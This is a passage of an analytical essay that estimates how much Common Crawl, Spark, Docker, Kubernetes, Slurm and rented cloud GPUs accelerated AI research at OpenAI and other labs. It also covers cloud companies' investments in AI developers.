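| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% |

The lower figure, 60%, is the better measure of what Common Crawl contributed to GPT-3, because it describes the text used in training rather than all the text OpenAI had collected. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, about 180 billion of 410 billion tokens.

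### The Mozilla study

Baack makes the strongest published claim for Common Crawl's importance in a study for the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. He collected 47 text-generating language models published between 2019 and October 2023, mainly from two surveys of the field, and checked each model's paper for its training data. At least 30 of the models (64%) used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, because some developers, including those of GPT-4 and Llama 2, did not disclose their data. He also interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each, and read its mailing list and website, to learn how the organisation works.

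Baack writes that generative AI in its current form "would probably not be possible without Common Crawl", because it supplied most of the data behind the original ChatGPT model and much of the data for later models. In the conference version, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, he makes the same claim about GPT-3 without the "probably".

Neither version examines what developers would have used instead. Baack acknowledges that he did not interview any of them about their choice of data. His figures show that Common Crawl was popular, but, as with Fogel's wheat merchants, popularity doesn't show how much anyone would have lost without it. Some of its use was also a matter of convention. BigScience, an international project to build an open language model, included Common Crawl partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with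 earlier models.

### What OpenAI and Google could have used

Without Common Crawl, OpenAI would still have had 89 billion tokens of other text. To train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, it would have had to use all of that text about 3.4 times, as it actually did with Wikipedia. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues later found in experiments that language models lose little when trained on the same text up to four times. But three-quarters of OpenAI's remaining text would have been books, so GPT-3 would probably have learned less about the many subjects that people discuss mainly online.

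A better substitute for Common Crawl would have been for OpenAI to crawl the web itself. It had already done this on a small scale for WebText, GPT-2's training data, by collecting pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. Its later version, WebText2, was about a tenth of the size needed to replace the Common Crawl text GPT-3 was trained on, and OpenAI could have expanded it by following links from those pages.

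Nagel's figures suggest that 20 small machines, working at Common Crawl's usual pace, could have fetched enough pages for GPT-3 in a month. The figures imply about 3 kilobytes of compressed text per page, so OpenAI's 45 terabytes came to about 15 billion pages. GPT-3 was trained on 44% of the text that survived the filters, so 6.6 billion pages would have been enough. With a less strict filter, a single crawl might have been enough. Google's C4 dataset, made for T5, has 172 billion tokens from one crawl, almost as many as GPT-3 was trained on from Common Crawl.

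The engineers would have had to do more than fetch the pages. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawler is "difficult to start and operate", and some spam sites trap crawlers in endless links. But the Nutch crawler was free, and OpenAI could have done much of this work while it prepared its computers and training code. Not having Common Crawl would probably have delayed GPT-3 by no more than four months.

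Without Common Crawl, Google would have lost almost nothing, since it had been crawling the web for two decades. It used Common Crawl for C4 anyway, perhaps because it could then publish the dataset. Its sister company DeepMind showed in 2021 that a large model could be trained with little data from Common Crawl. About half of the training mix for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, came from web pages that DeepMind had gathered itself, and only a tenth came from C4. Baack lists Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI among the companies with their own crawlers. These companies could all have replaced Common Crawl for their own use, so Baack's claim is too strong for the models that started the boom.

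### Universities and open projects would have waited longer

Baack found that almost everyone else who discloses their training data relies on Common Crawl. This includes the BigScience researchers and EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group and published a large text collection and the Pythia models. He notes that researchers and smaller companies built the most open models because they did not have to collect terabytes of web pages first.

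The best alternative for open groups was to copy OpenAI's method of collecting pages linked from Reddit, as EleutherAI did. But such collections are small. Penedo and colleagues treat about 28 billion tokens as the right amount for a model of 1.7 billion parameters. By that ratio, the 19 billion tokens of WebText2 suit a model of about 1.2 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2. Open groups could have repeated the text or added books, but they would have struggled to train anything close to GPT-3's size.

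Without Common Crawl, the open projects would probably have started one to two years later, although this is little more than a guess. The main obstacle to replacing it would have been finding someone willing to publish billions of other people's pages, at some legal risk, and to keep doing so for years. Money would have mattered less, since Common Crawl had only one employee when GPT-3 appeared. Companies with crawlers had little reason to publish the pages they collected. The Internet Archive had been saving pages since 1996, but as a library for people to browse, and it might have taken time to agree to bulk downloads for AI.

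The effect on the most advanced models would have been much smaller, because open groups were following the large companies at the time. Common Crawl mainly reduced the companies' lead. It also let outsiders examine what models learn from, which is difficult when a company keeps its own crawl secret.

### Which tools are still in use

Hadoop still runs the crawl. Apache Nutch's *Nutch Change Log* lists an upgrade to Hadoop 3.4.2, released in 2025. Common Crawl's pages are still on Amazon's storage service, and users often look them up through an index in Parquet, a file format released in 2013 for use with Hadoop. Parquet stores each column of a table separately, so someone who wants only pages in Malayalam can search the language column without reading the others. In 2022 this index took up 0.3% of Common Crawl's storage but received 11.6% of the requests, according to Nagel. Parquet is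 a good example of the storage formats Byrnes had in mind, and it dates from the years he named.

Spark has done less well in preparing text for training. Hugging Face wrote its own library, datatrove, for FineWeb and used it to turn 96 crawls into 15 trillion tokens, about 37 times as many as in GPT-3's Common Crawl portion. For Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, the Allen Institute for AI wrote one new tool to process data and another to remove duplicates from trillions of tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Duplicates in some other open datasets are removed with Bloom filters, which OpenAI had replaced with Spark in its test checks.

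| Job | GPT-3 (2020) | Later open datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Hadoop, at Common Crawl | Hadoop, at Common Crawl |
| Judging quality | Word counts from Spark | Hand-written rules and neural networks |
| Removing near-duplicates | MinHash in Spark | MinHash in purpose-built tools, or Bloom filters |

MinHash has outlasted the software that OpenAI ran it on. Penedo and colleagues also found that using it on a larger scale can make the training text worse. They first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. Models trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens were hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% they kept was worse than the 90% they deleted, because it contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear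 in later crawls, so they had been removed as duplicates. When the team removed duplicates only within each crawl, it kept 20 trillion tokens and got better models. This method is also easier to compute, since pages from different crawls don't have to be compared.

Developers increasingly use GPUs to judge the quality of web pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, the team had a large language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens with the small model took 6,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $12,000 at $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for the same kind of GPU.

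These replacements suggest that OpenAI could have managed without Spark too. Pages are easy to process independently, and Nagel tells users that Hadoop, Spark or "any other framework" will work. The reference for datatrove credits only five people, though they already knew which steps had worked for others. In 2020, OpenAI's engineers would have needed perhaps a few extra weeks to write their own filters or adapt them to Hadoop, delaying GPT-3 by at most that long.

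## Containers and Kubernetes at OpenAI

OpenAI could have prepared GPT-3's text without Spark, though it would have taken a few weeks longer. Its researchers relied much more on Docker and Kubernetes, the two tools Byrnes gave as examples. From 2016 they used both for most of their experiments, and the company's engineers described the results in detail, including the failures. The engineers reported that Kubernetes saved researchers a good deal of trouble, but OpenAI ran its largest projects without it for several years.

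### What the researchers got

*Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016), by AlexNet co-author Ilya Sutskever and three OpenAI colleagues, says that "the quality of a group's infrastructure is a multiplier on progress". It describes two stages of research. A researcher first tries an idea on a small problem, ideally by logging into a machine, running a script and getting a result in less than an hour. If the idea looks good, the researcher moves on to larger datasets, more GPUs and jobs that last for days.

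Their example was a project on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network can succeed by making the same convincing image every time. Tim Salimans thought of giving the second network a whole batch of images at once so that it could detect the repetition, and he tested this quickly on small pictures. Ian Goodfellow then scaled the model up to ImageNet. Each run now needed several GPUs and many days, and he logged every result carefully because he could do so few runs.

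Kubernetes helped mostly with the second stage. It required every job to run in a Docker container, which fixed the library versions and kept a copy of the code. Building a new container added seconds to each attempt, so OpenAI wrote a tool that sent code from a researcher's laptop into a standard image instead. Researchers specified how many machines of each type a job needed, and Kubernetes placed the job on free ones.

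When too few machines were free, a program called an autoscaler rented more. OpenAI wrote its own because Amazon's version added machines a few at a time until there were enough, whereas OpenAI's could get the exact requirements of the waiting jobs from the cluster. It also stopped assigning work to idle machines and returned them. A project could therefore expand suddenly onto rented GPUs.

Kubernetes also made it easier to move work. OpenAI switched from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's in early 2017 and ran further clusters in its own datacentres. The commands were the same on every cluster, so several teams sent their experiments to whichever had room.

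The first stage of research hardly used this infrastructure. OpenAI kept a separate set of machines for small tests, which researchers could log into directly, because large-scale infrastructure "often ends up making the simple cases harder". In *Engineering at OpenAI*, Olsson (2017) listed infrastructure as one part of engineers' work for research, alongside building datasets and simulated environments, and writing tests and benchmarks.

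### Thirty times faster, or six

The most impressive number about Kubernetes at OpenAI comes from *OpenAI* (2018), a case study by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the industry body that promotes Kubernetes. In its headline figures, the case study reports that the time for "launching and scaling experiments" fell from 2–3 months to 2–3 days, roughly a thirtyfold gain.

Christopher Berner, then OpenAI's head of infrastructure, described the experience of one researcher who was working on a new distributed training system. The researcher had an experiment running in two or three days, and within "a week or two" it was using hundreds of GPUs. Berner said the same job could easily have taken a couple of months before.

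The headline therefore compares the new time to start an experiment with the old time to start *and* scale it. If a couple of months is 60 days, the whole task became roughly four to nine times faster (60/14 to 60/7). The Kubernetes project's website has the same interview without the thirtyfold figure.

A four- to ninefold gain would still be large, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller gain on most projects. Berner was comparing the project with his estimate of how long it would have taken before, rather than with the recorded time of a similar project. The researcher was also building software for training on many machines at once, so getting machines to work together was a big part of the research. Someone studying a new kind of network would spend less time on that. Kubernetes also wasn't the only change, since two OpenAI teams had written tools on top of it that turned a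 few lines of Python into a running experiment.

A second example in the case study has a similar problem. OpenAI's games team had been using shared development machines and managing some rented ones by hand. After moving to the company's first Kubernetes cluster in its own datacentre, the team scaled up its experiments tenfold without much extra engineering. Some of that increase must have come from the new cluster's hardware, and Berner gave no figures to separate the effect of the hardware from that of Kubernetes.

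### What share of research is launching jobs?

The bottleneck formula turns these numbers into an effect on research as a whole. Ten days instead of 60 makes *k* = 6, near the middle of the range. If launching and scaling jobs takes 10% of research time, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.9 + 0.1/6) = 1.09

so research goes 9% faster. If launching takes 30% of the time, research goes 33% faster.

| Launching gets faster by | Launching is 5% of research time | 10% | 30% |
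|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| 6 times | 4% | 9% | 33% |
| 9 times | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| 30 times (the headline) | 5% | 11% | 41% |

The exaggeration in the headline matters little, since going from 6 to 30 adds only two percentage points in the 10% column. The share of time matters far more, but none of OpenAI's posts includes it.

OpenAI's description of how research proceeds suggests that Kubernetes could shorten a fairly small share of the total time. Researchers ran their quick tests on machines outside the cluster. Later runs took days once they had started, and Kubernetes could not reduce the time spent waiting for GPUs to finish.

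Newer evidence comes from other laboratories. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of jobs at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023. Half of the GPU jobs lasted two minutes or less, and about 40% of jobs failed, often soon after starting. In one of the two clusters, tests of partly trained models made up 93% of the jobs but used less than 1% of the GPU time. Developers who start so many short jobs will notice even minor difficulties in starting them. But the job records don't show how many hours people lost.

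The loss of time was clearer at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the maker of Olmo 3. About 150 of its researchers share thousands of GPUs, and at any moment want two to three times as many as there are. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, reports that some researchers kept GPUs occupied with jobs that did nothing, because they could not otherwise get one quickly when they needed to find a bug. Researchers could also mark their jobs as high priority, and eventually every running job had that mark.

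Ai2 replaced the priorities with budgets of GPU time for each team. *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, reports that one debugging job in ten waited two hours or more before the change, and 30 seconds or more afterwards. Scheduling can evidently delay researchers considerably. However, Ai2 solved the problem with a better rule for sharing GPUs, which doesn't depend on Kubernetes. Its GPUs were 98% occupied before and after the change. When GPUs are that scarce, a tool that lets everyone launch experiments faster will mostly lengthen the queue.

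It seems reasonable to guess that an ordinary OpenAI researcher around 2017 spent 10% of their time launching and scaling jobs. The 30% column fits people who worked on distributed training, like the researcher Berner described.

### OpenAI's biggest projects went around it

In January 2018 OpenAI was running one Kubernetes cluster of more than 2,500 machines. Its largest jobs controlled rented virtual machines directly instead of using Kubernetes, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018), but its engineers considered Kubernetes ideal for most other experiments.

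After OpenAI's cluster passed 500 machines, researchers' commands began to time out because the database that recorded the cluster's state was on a slow disk. After it passed 1,000, the database reached its storage limit and stopped accepting updates. Every machine then failed its health check, and the autoscaler's rules called for terminating all of them. OpenAI added a check to prevent the autoscaler from shutting down more than half the cluster at once.

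Container networking also slowed distributed training. Two machines could exchange 10–15 gigabits a second directly, but containers on those machines could exchange only about 2, because their traffic passed through an extra layer of networking software. At that speed, the 1-gigabyte gradient that Coates and colleagues used as an example would take four seconds to send, instead of less than one. Researchers could turn the layer off for their own jobs, but they then lost some of the isolation that containers are meant to provide.

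A program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 strained the cluster most. Its container was about 17 gigabytes and often took half an hour to download to a new machine, and everyone else's containers had to wait behind it. In the 2019 Datadog talk *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI*, a member of OpenAI's infrastructure team said that Kubernetes "wasn't quite scaling the way we needed it to" and that OpenAI therefore wrote a replacement called Rapid, which treated whole virtual machines as its units of work.

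Partway through the project, the Dota team moved to a different cloud company and went from 60,000 processor cores to 128,000, with little disruption to the researchers. Berner had credited Kubernetes with making such moves easy, but the team used OpenAI's own software for this one. The Dota program beat the world champions in 2019.

GPT-2 used Rcall, a lighter in-house tool that could send the same code either to Kubernetes or straight to Google's cloud. Researchers could therefore debug on spare GPUs in a Kubernetes cluster and move to plain virtual machines as needed. Another researcher later reused some of GPT-2's code, also developed at OpenAI, for MuseNet, a model that writes music.

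These two projects are unusually good evidence of what would have happened without Kubernetes. At the same company in the same years, teams that couldn't rely on it for their largest runs wrote other software and still got results. The comparison makes the substitutes look a little better than it should, because Rapid's builders had already learned from running the project on Kubernetes, and OpenAI could hire better engineers than most companies.

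OpenAI later went back to Kubernetes. In the 2019 talk, the infrastructure team said it planned to make Kubernetes its main platform because the software could now handle larger clusters. By 2021, when OpenAI published *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes*, the company was using Kubernetes for models such as GPT-3, and its engineers valued being able to "scale up without changing their code". OpenAI already had working alternatives, so it probably went back because Kubernetes saved it some effort.

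### Slurm, the substitute from supercomputing

Berner compares Kubernetes only with managing machines by hand, which is how OpenAI began, on machines rented from Amazon. OpenAI found that fixing the autoscaling in Kubernetes was easier than rebuilding the logging, monitoring and other tools that came with it. But a laboratory without Kubernetes could have used Slurm instead, a free program that supercomputing centres have used since the early 2000s to share out their machines. The user writes a short script that states how many machines the job needs, and Slurm holds the job in a queue until it can provide all of them together.

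Suppose a project would take 100 days with machines managed by hand, including 30 days spent launching and scaling jobs. Kubernetes does that work six times as fast, which cuts the 30 days to 5 and the whole project to 75. If Slurm took twice as long as Kubernetes, the work would take 10 days and the project 80. Kubernetes would then make research 33% faster than managing machines by hand, but only 7% faster than using Slurm. If launching and scaling took only 10 of the original 100 days, the advantage over Slurm would be about 2%. The factor of two is an assumption, and it probably overstates Kubernetes's advantage for large training runs.

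Large training runs need all their machines at once, but Kubernetes was not designed for that and places containers one by one. OpenAI's engineers explained that if two experiments each request the whole cluster, Kubernetes might start half of each, and then neither could proceed. They tried several custom schedulers before finding an add-on that solved the problem. They also had to write software to divide machines fairly among teams, borrowing ideas from traditional job schedulers, which already had such features. CNCF acknowledges in *Gang scheduling and topology-aware placement for AI training in Kubernetes* (2026), published in November, that the built-in scheduler still can't meet the needs of distributed AI training.

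In *On OpenAI's Kubernetes Cluster*, Rickard argues that Kubernetes is more pleasant than supercomputing software for developers, who already work with containers, and that it better handles different kinds of machines being added and removed. Rickard writes that supercomputing software could do much of the same, but users would have to build those features themselves. Rickard used to work on Kubernetes and admits to being biased, but the point about changing machines is fair for a company that rented them by the hour.

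Kubernetes may also recover better when machines fail. Lockwood explains in *System architecture* that under Slurm, one crashed machine stops the whole training job. On Kubernetes, developers can add a program called Ray, which restarts the lost part on a spare machine while the rest of the job survives. Lockwood thinks this alone makes Kubernetes better for training. But the benefit depends on Ray. OpenAI's biggest jobs in 2021 ran on Kubernetes with MPI, the supercomputing standard that the Stanford researchers had used in 2013. If one container failed, the entire job stopped and restarted from its last saved copy, much as under Slurm.

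Docker would have been even easier to replace. In 2016 OpenAI already used Anaconda, which installs matching versions of Python libraries, and built images of whole virtual machines with another tool. Either could have given researchers a consistent set of software, though a machine image is slower to build and change than a container. OpenAI's speaker in 2019 hoped that researchers put their code in some kind of container, but said this "doesn't always happen."

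### What the large laboratories use now

The largest AI developers are divided between Kubernetes and Slurm, and several use both. Lockwood calls it a "common myth" that AI developers use Kubernetes while scientists use Slurm.

OpenAI still relies on Kubernetes. It recently advertised for people to run very large Kubernetes clusters for training its most advanced models, in *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*. Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Kubernetes service, which can manage up to 100,000 machines as one cluster, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads*. Anthropic has added its own schedulers on top, including one called Cartographer, as its engineer Nova DasSarma explained in a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

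Slurm has meanwhile spread from supercomputing into AI. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use it for some tasks, including parts of training. Meta also has an in-house scheduler, MAST. *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (@Scale, 2024) describes how Meta's engineers adapted MAST for large language models so that the parts of a model that exchange the most data sit close together on the network. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced that it had bought SchedMD, Slurm's main developer. NVIDIA says more than half of the hundred fastest supercomputers use Slurm.

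| Developer | Kubernetes | Slurm | In-house scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | – | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | Some tasks | On top of Kubernetes |
| Microsoft AI | Yes, with Ray | – | – |
| Meta | – | Some tasks | MAST |
| Mistral | – | Some tasks | – |
| Black Forest Labs | Running finished models | Training | – |
| NVIDIA | Underneath Slurm | On top of Kubernetes | – |

Companies disclose little about their clusters, so a dash means only that the developer has not publicly described using that kind of scheduler for AI training.

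The setup in the last row of the table, Slurm on top of Kubernetes, is becoming more common. NVIDIA uses a program called Slinky to run it on clusters of more than 8,000 GPUs, which exchange data as fast as they do under Slurm without containers. Microsoft's *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky*, a guide from November 2026, gives a practical reason: "Researchers know Slurm; infrastructure teams increasingly work with Kubernetes." The two programs overlap, but Kubernetes is good at keeping the machines healthy and up to date, while Slurm is good at deciding whose training job runs next.

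The variety of systems is good evidence that training large models doesn't require Kubernetes. Habit also seems to explain some of the choices. Lockwood thinks Anthropic uses Kubernetes because its founders came from OpenAI, which suggests that neither system is so much better that everyone has had to adopt it.

But comparing companies can't show that the choice makes no difference. If Kubernetes made research 5% faster, a lab that used it for two years would be about five weeks ahead of an otherwise identical one. Differences in chips, data and staff between OpenAI and Meta would hide a lead that small.

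The Shanghai AI Laboratory offers a closer comparison, because in 2023 it had two clusters of about the same size, one on Slurm and the other on Kubernetes. The median GPU job lasted two minutes on both. Engineers kept the chips busy under either scheduler, with the median GPU 97% busy on the Slurm cluster and 99% busy on the Kubernetes one. The two-point gap could easily come from the hardware or the kind of work, since the Kubernetes cluster was newer, with faster connections, and its average job requested 27 GPUs instead of 6. None of these figures measures how much effort researchers had to put in.

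About four years passed between OpenAI's first Kubernetes clusters and GPT-3. At the earlier estimates of 2% and 7%, the same amount of research would have taken roughly one to three months longer with Slurm. That is probably too high for GPT-3, because it assumes all the research ran on Kubernetes and never waited for GPUs. A delay of a few weeks is more likely. Dota 2 and GPT-2 would have been delayed less, since OpenAI had built other ways to run them. Google would have had almost no delay, because it had been running its own programs on Borg for years before it released Kubernetes as open source.

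## Rented computers and cloud companies' money

Kubernetes and Slurm can only allocate machines that someone has paid for. OpenAI got many of its first machines from Amazon at a heavy discount, and from 2019 Microsoft supplied the computers and much of the money to pay for them. Cloud companies may have helped deep learning more by supplying computers and money than by supplying software.

### Renting a GPU or buying one

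Amazon started renting out GPUs on 15 November 2010. Each machine had two of Nvidia's professional Tesla M2050 cards and cost $2.10 an hour, according to AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type*. A customer could run up to eight machines at once without requesting a higher limit. In its press release, Amazon (2010) said that GPU computing had been "out of reach" for many organisations because of its cost.

That was a fair description of professional cards, but gaming cards were cheap, and faster for neural networks. The M2050 could do 515 billion high-precision operations a second, or about 1.03 trillion at the lower precision that neural networks used. The GTX 580, the gaming card that AlexNet's builders used, could do about 1.58 trillion at that lower precision. On Amazon's machine, AlexNet would have taken roughly eight or nine days to train instead of five or six, and would have cost $400 to $460.

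Customers could also reserve a machine for a year by paying $5,630 upfront and then $0.74 an hour, according to the blog Perils of Parallel (2010). The table compares both prices with the cost of buying a desktop computer with two gaming cards, assumed to be $2,500.

| Time in use | Rented by the hour | Rented with a reservation | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | $450 | $5,800 | $2,500 |
| 50 days | $2,500 | $6,500 | $2,500 |
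| 1 year | $18,400 | $12,100 | $2,500 |

Running the desktop computer for a full year would add about $430 in electricity, if it drew 700 watts and power cost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting therefore made sense for someone who wanted to train one large network once. Anyone who trained networks for more than about seven weeks saved money by buying, and got faster cards. AlexNet's builders used their own cards, even though Amazon had been renting out GPUs for almost two years by the time they won the ImageNet competition.

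Amazon was also slow to offer newer chips. Its P2 machines of autumn 2016 were its first new ones for general GPU computing since 2010, according to TOP500 (2016), the organisation that ranks supercomputers. In between, it had added only the G2, which it intended for graphics. The G2 could not correct memory errors and was poor at high-precision arithmetic, so it was a bad choice for many scientific simulations. Neural networks need neither feature, so researchers could use the G2, which cost 65 cents an hour for one GPU, compared with 90 cents for the P2.

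By 2025, an H100, a GPU commonly used to train large models, cost about $2 an hour to rent. It does roughly a thousand times as many operations a second as the M2050, though on less precise numbers, for about twice the rent. A dollar therefore buys some 500 times as much arithmetic as in 2010. Nearly all of this improvement came from better chips, and people who buy their GPUs have benefited just as much.

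### One experiment, 1,600 GPUs

Renting is more useful when a project suddenly needs many more machines. In its 2016 account of its infrastructure, OpenAI described an experiment that began on a single Titan X, a gaming card, then moved to 60 of them, and within a few weeks needed nearly 1,600 of Amazon's GPUs. OpenAI ran its Titan Xs in its own servers and rented machines for work that outgrew them.

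Sixteen hundred Titan Xs would have cost about $1.6 million, and most of them might have stood idle once the experiment ended. The rented GPUs were weaker, however. They were probably G2s, because OpenAI published its account in August 2016, a month before the P2 appeared. A G2 did about 2.5 trillion operations a second and a Titan X more than 6 trillion, so 1,600 G2s could do the work of at most about 600 Titan Xs. If the experiment ran on all 1,600 for three days, OpenAI's own 60 cards would have needed about a month.

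That is a delay of roughly four weeks for one unusually large experiment. OpenAI did not name the experiment or say how often its researchers needed so many machines. Without rented GPUs, a laboratory would have bought more of its own and kept them busy by making researchers wait their turn.

At the list price, three days on 1,600 G2s would have cost about $75,000, but OpenAI paid far less. It described Amazon's computing as a donation. Court documents that GeekWire examined show that the terms were $10 million for $50 million of computing. GeekWire also reports that Microsoft won OpenAI's business later in 2016 by offering $60 million of computing for the same $10 million, a sixth of the list price, and at first wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" its cloud, Azure. Microsoft's internal slides mention a "halo effect" for its own new GPU service. Both companies gave the young research laboratory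 these discounts because they wanted the publicity.

The discounts had a limit. In August 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Microsoft for much more computing power to train the program that played Dota 2. He estimated the need at about $300 million at list prices, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work*. A Microsoft executive wrote that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". OpenAI signed a contract with Google for the project instead. So by 2017 losing any one cloud company would have done OpenAI little harm, because another was ready to replace it.

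### What Amazon's cloud did for startups

OpenAI was an unusual customer. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) used the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud as a natural experiment to study how cheap rented servers affected young companies in general. Founders of online businesses, who previously had to buy servers for the customers they hoped to have, could now rent a few and add more as customers arrived. Companies developing drugs or new chips gained much less.

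The three economists studied 8,961 American startups that received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010. They sorted the startups by sector, using how often words such as "online" and "web" appeared in company descriptions. They classed eight sectors, including software, retail and media, as affected by the cloud. The comparison group included drugs, medical devices, energy, computer hardware and semiconductors. They treated any change in the affected sectors after 2006, beyond the change in the comparison group, as the effect of the cloud.

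In the affected sectors, the number of newly funded startups rose from about 375 a year before 2006 to more than 700 afterwards. In the other sectors, it rose from about 350 to 450. If the affected sectors had grown only as fast as the others, they would have reached about 480 a year, so this simple comparison attributes about 220 extra startups a year to the cloud.

First investments were 15% to 27% smaller than they would otherwise have been, a fall of $670,000 to $1.3 million. But companies that survived for three years or more raised as much money in total as before. Renting only postponed the expense, because a rented server costs more than an owned one over its life. Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015, then moved them to its own to save money.

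A simple model in the paper explains why cheaper first tests lead investors to back different companies. An investor pays for a first stage and continues only if it goes well. The lowest chance of first-stage success that is worth funding is

*X* / (*pV* − *Y*)

where *X* is the cost of the first stage, *Y* the cost of the second, *V* the company's value if it succeeds, and *p* the chance of success for a company that has reached the second stage. Suppose *p* is 40%, *V* is $100 million and *Y* is $10 million. If the first stage costs $4 million, the investor needs a 13% chance that it will go well. If renting servers cuts that cost to $2 million, a 7% chance is enough.

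Investors began to back riskier startups. Founders in the affected sectors became younger and less experienced, and more of their companies failed. Companies that raised a second round had gained 15% to 20% more in value since their first round than similar companies in other sectors. Investors also became less likely to take a board seat. Other changes at the time, such as the spread of open-source software, may have contributed, but the effects largely disappeared when Ewens and colleagues reran their analysis as if the cloud had arrived a year earlier or later.

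Money therefore shifted towards ideas that founders could test quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies received a smaller share, although their combined funding did not fall. However, by the paper's counts, the number of new chip companies that investors funded fell from about 44 a year before 2006 to 19 a year afterwards. The rising cost of designing chips could explain much of that fall, and Ewens and colleagues do not attribute it to the cloud.

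The shift could have helped or hurt AI. Investors now wanted startups that could train a small network on a few GPUs and show customers the result, rather than laboratories that needed years of research and a supercomputer before they had anything to sell. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, so the venture capital in this study had little to do with its early years.

### Hadoop skills and company productivity

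*Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* (Tambe, 2014) measured what Hadoop, a big-data tool, was worth to the companies that adopted it. Hadoop is free and runs on cheap machines, so most of its cost is paying people who know how to use it. Tambe estimated each company's investment by counting employees who listed Hadoop as a skill on LinkedIn.

Tambe found that from 2006 to 2011, companies that invested in Hadoop had 3% faster productivity growth, but only if they owned a lot of data and were in places where other companies were also investing in Hadoop. Those places had experienced people to hire. More than 30% of workers with Hadoop skills were in Silicon Valley, which had only 4% of the country's computing jobs. Elsewhere, Tambe found no measurable return. Location made no difference for older databases, for which skilled workers were easy to find anywhere.

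In a 2016 research brief with the same title, Tambe also calls the 3% an output elasticity. That would mean a company with 10% more Hadoop investment produced about 0.3% more, which is different from growing 3% faster. Given this inconsistency, the figure is best read as a sign that the effect was small. The figure may also partly reflect which companies chose Hadoop, since well-run ones may have adopted it earlier.

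Neither study measures AI research. Ewens and colleagues study venture investments up to 2010, and Tambe studies business output up to 2011, so both stop before AlexNet. The benefits in Tambe's examples come from better marketing and faster reports. For example, the retailer Sears used Hadoop to analyse its loyalty-club members every week instead of every six weeks, which doesn't show how fast anyone could improve a neural network. Even if Hadoop had made an AI laboratory's research 3% faster, five years of work would have finished only about eight weeks sooner.

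The condition about nearby talent is more relevant. Google and OpenAI both owned or collected large amounts of data and could hire from the world's densest pool of Hadoop experts. If big-data skills helped AI research at all, both were well placed to benefit, and a laboratory in a city without such experts would have gained less from the same free software.

### How cloud companies came to pay for AI

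In early 2017 OpenAI concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing, according to its own timeline (OpenAI, 2024). Donors were unlikely to give that much. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing.

Microsoft had two main reasons to fund OpenAI, according to documents reported by GeekWire. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he saw how far ahead Google was in training models. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that most of the money Microsoft would make from OpenAI's success would come through Azure. Microsoft would have worried about Google even without a cloud business, and Bill Gates wanted the company to develop its own AI instead. But Azure let Microsoft profit from another company's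 model, which gave it a reason to fund one.

Other deals followed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about three of them. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) includes these publicly reported sums:

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
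|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's promised spending on that company's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this "circular spending", because much of the investment returns to the investor as payment for computing. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer spends $3 billion of it on that company's machines. If providing the computing costs the company 60 cents for each dollar it charges, it has spent a net $2.8 billion to get $4 billion worth of shares. One cloud company noted in its internal documents that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines to other customers or use them itself. A venture capital fund would have no such use for thousands of spare GPUs, so paying for them would be riskier for the fund.

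The sums have since become much larger. According to GeekWire, OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, and Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI.

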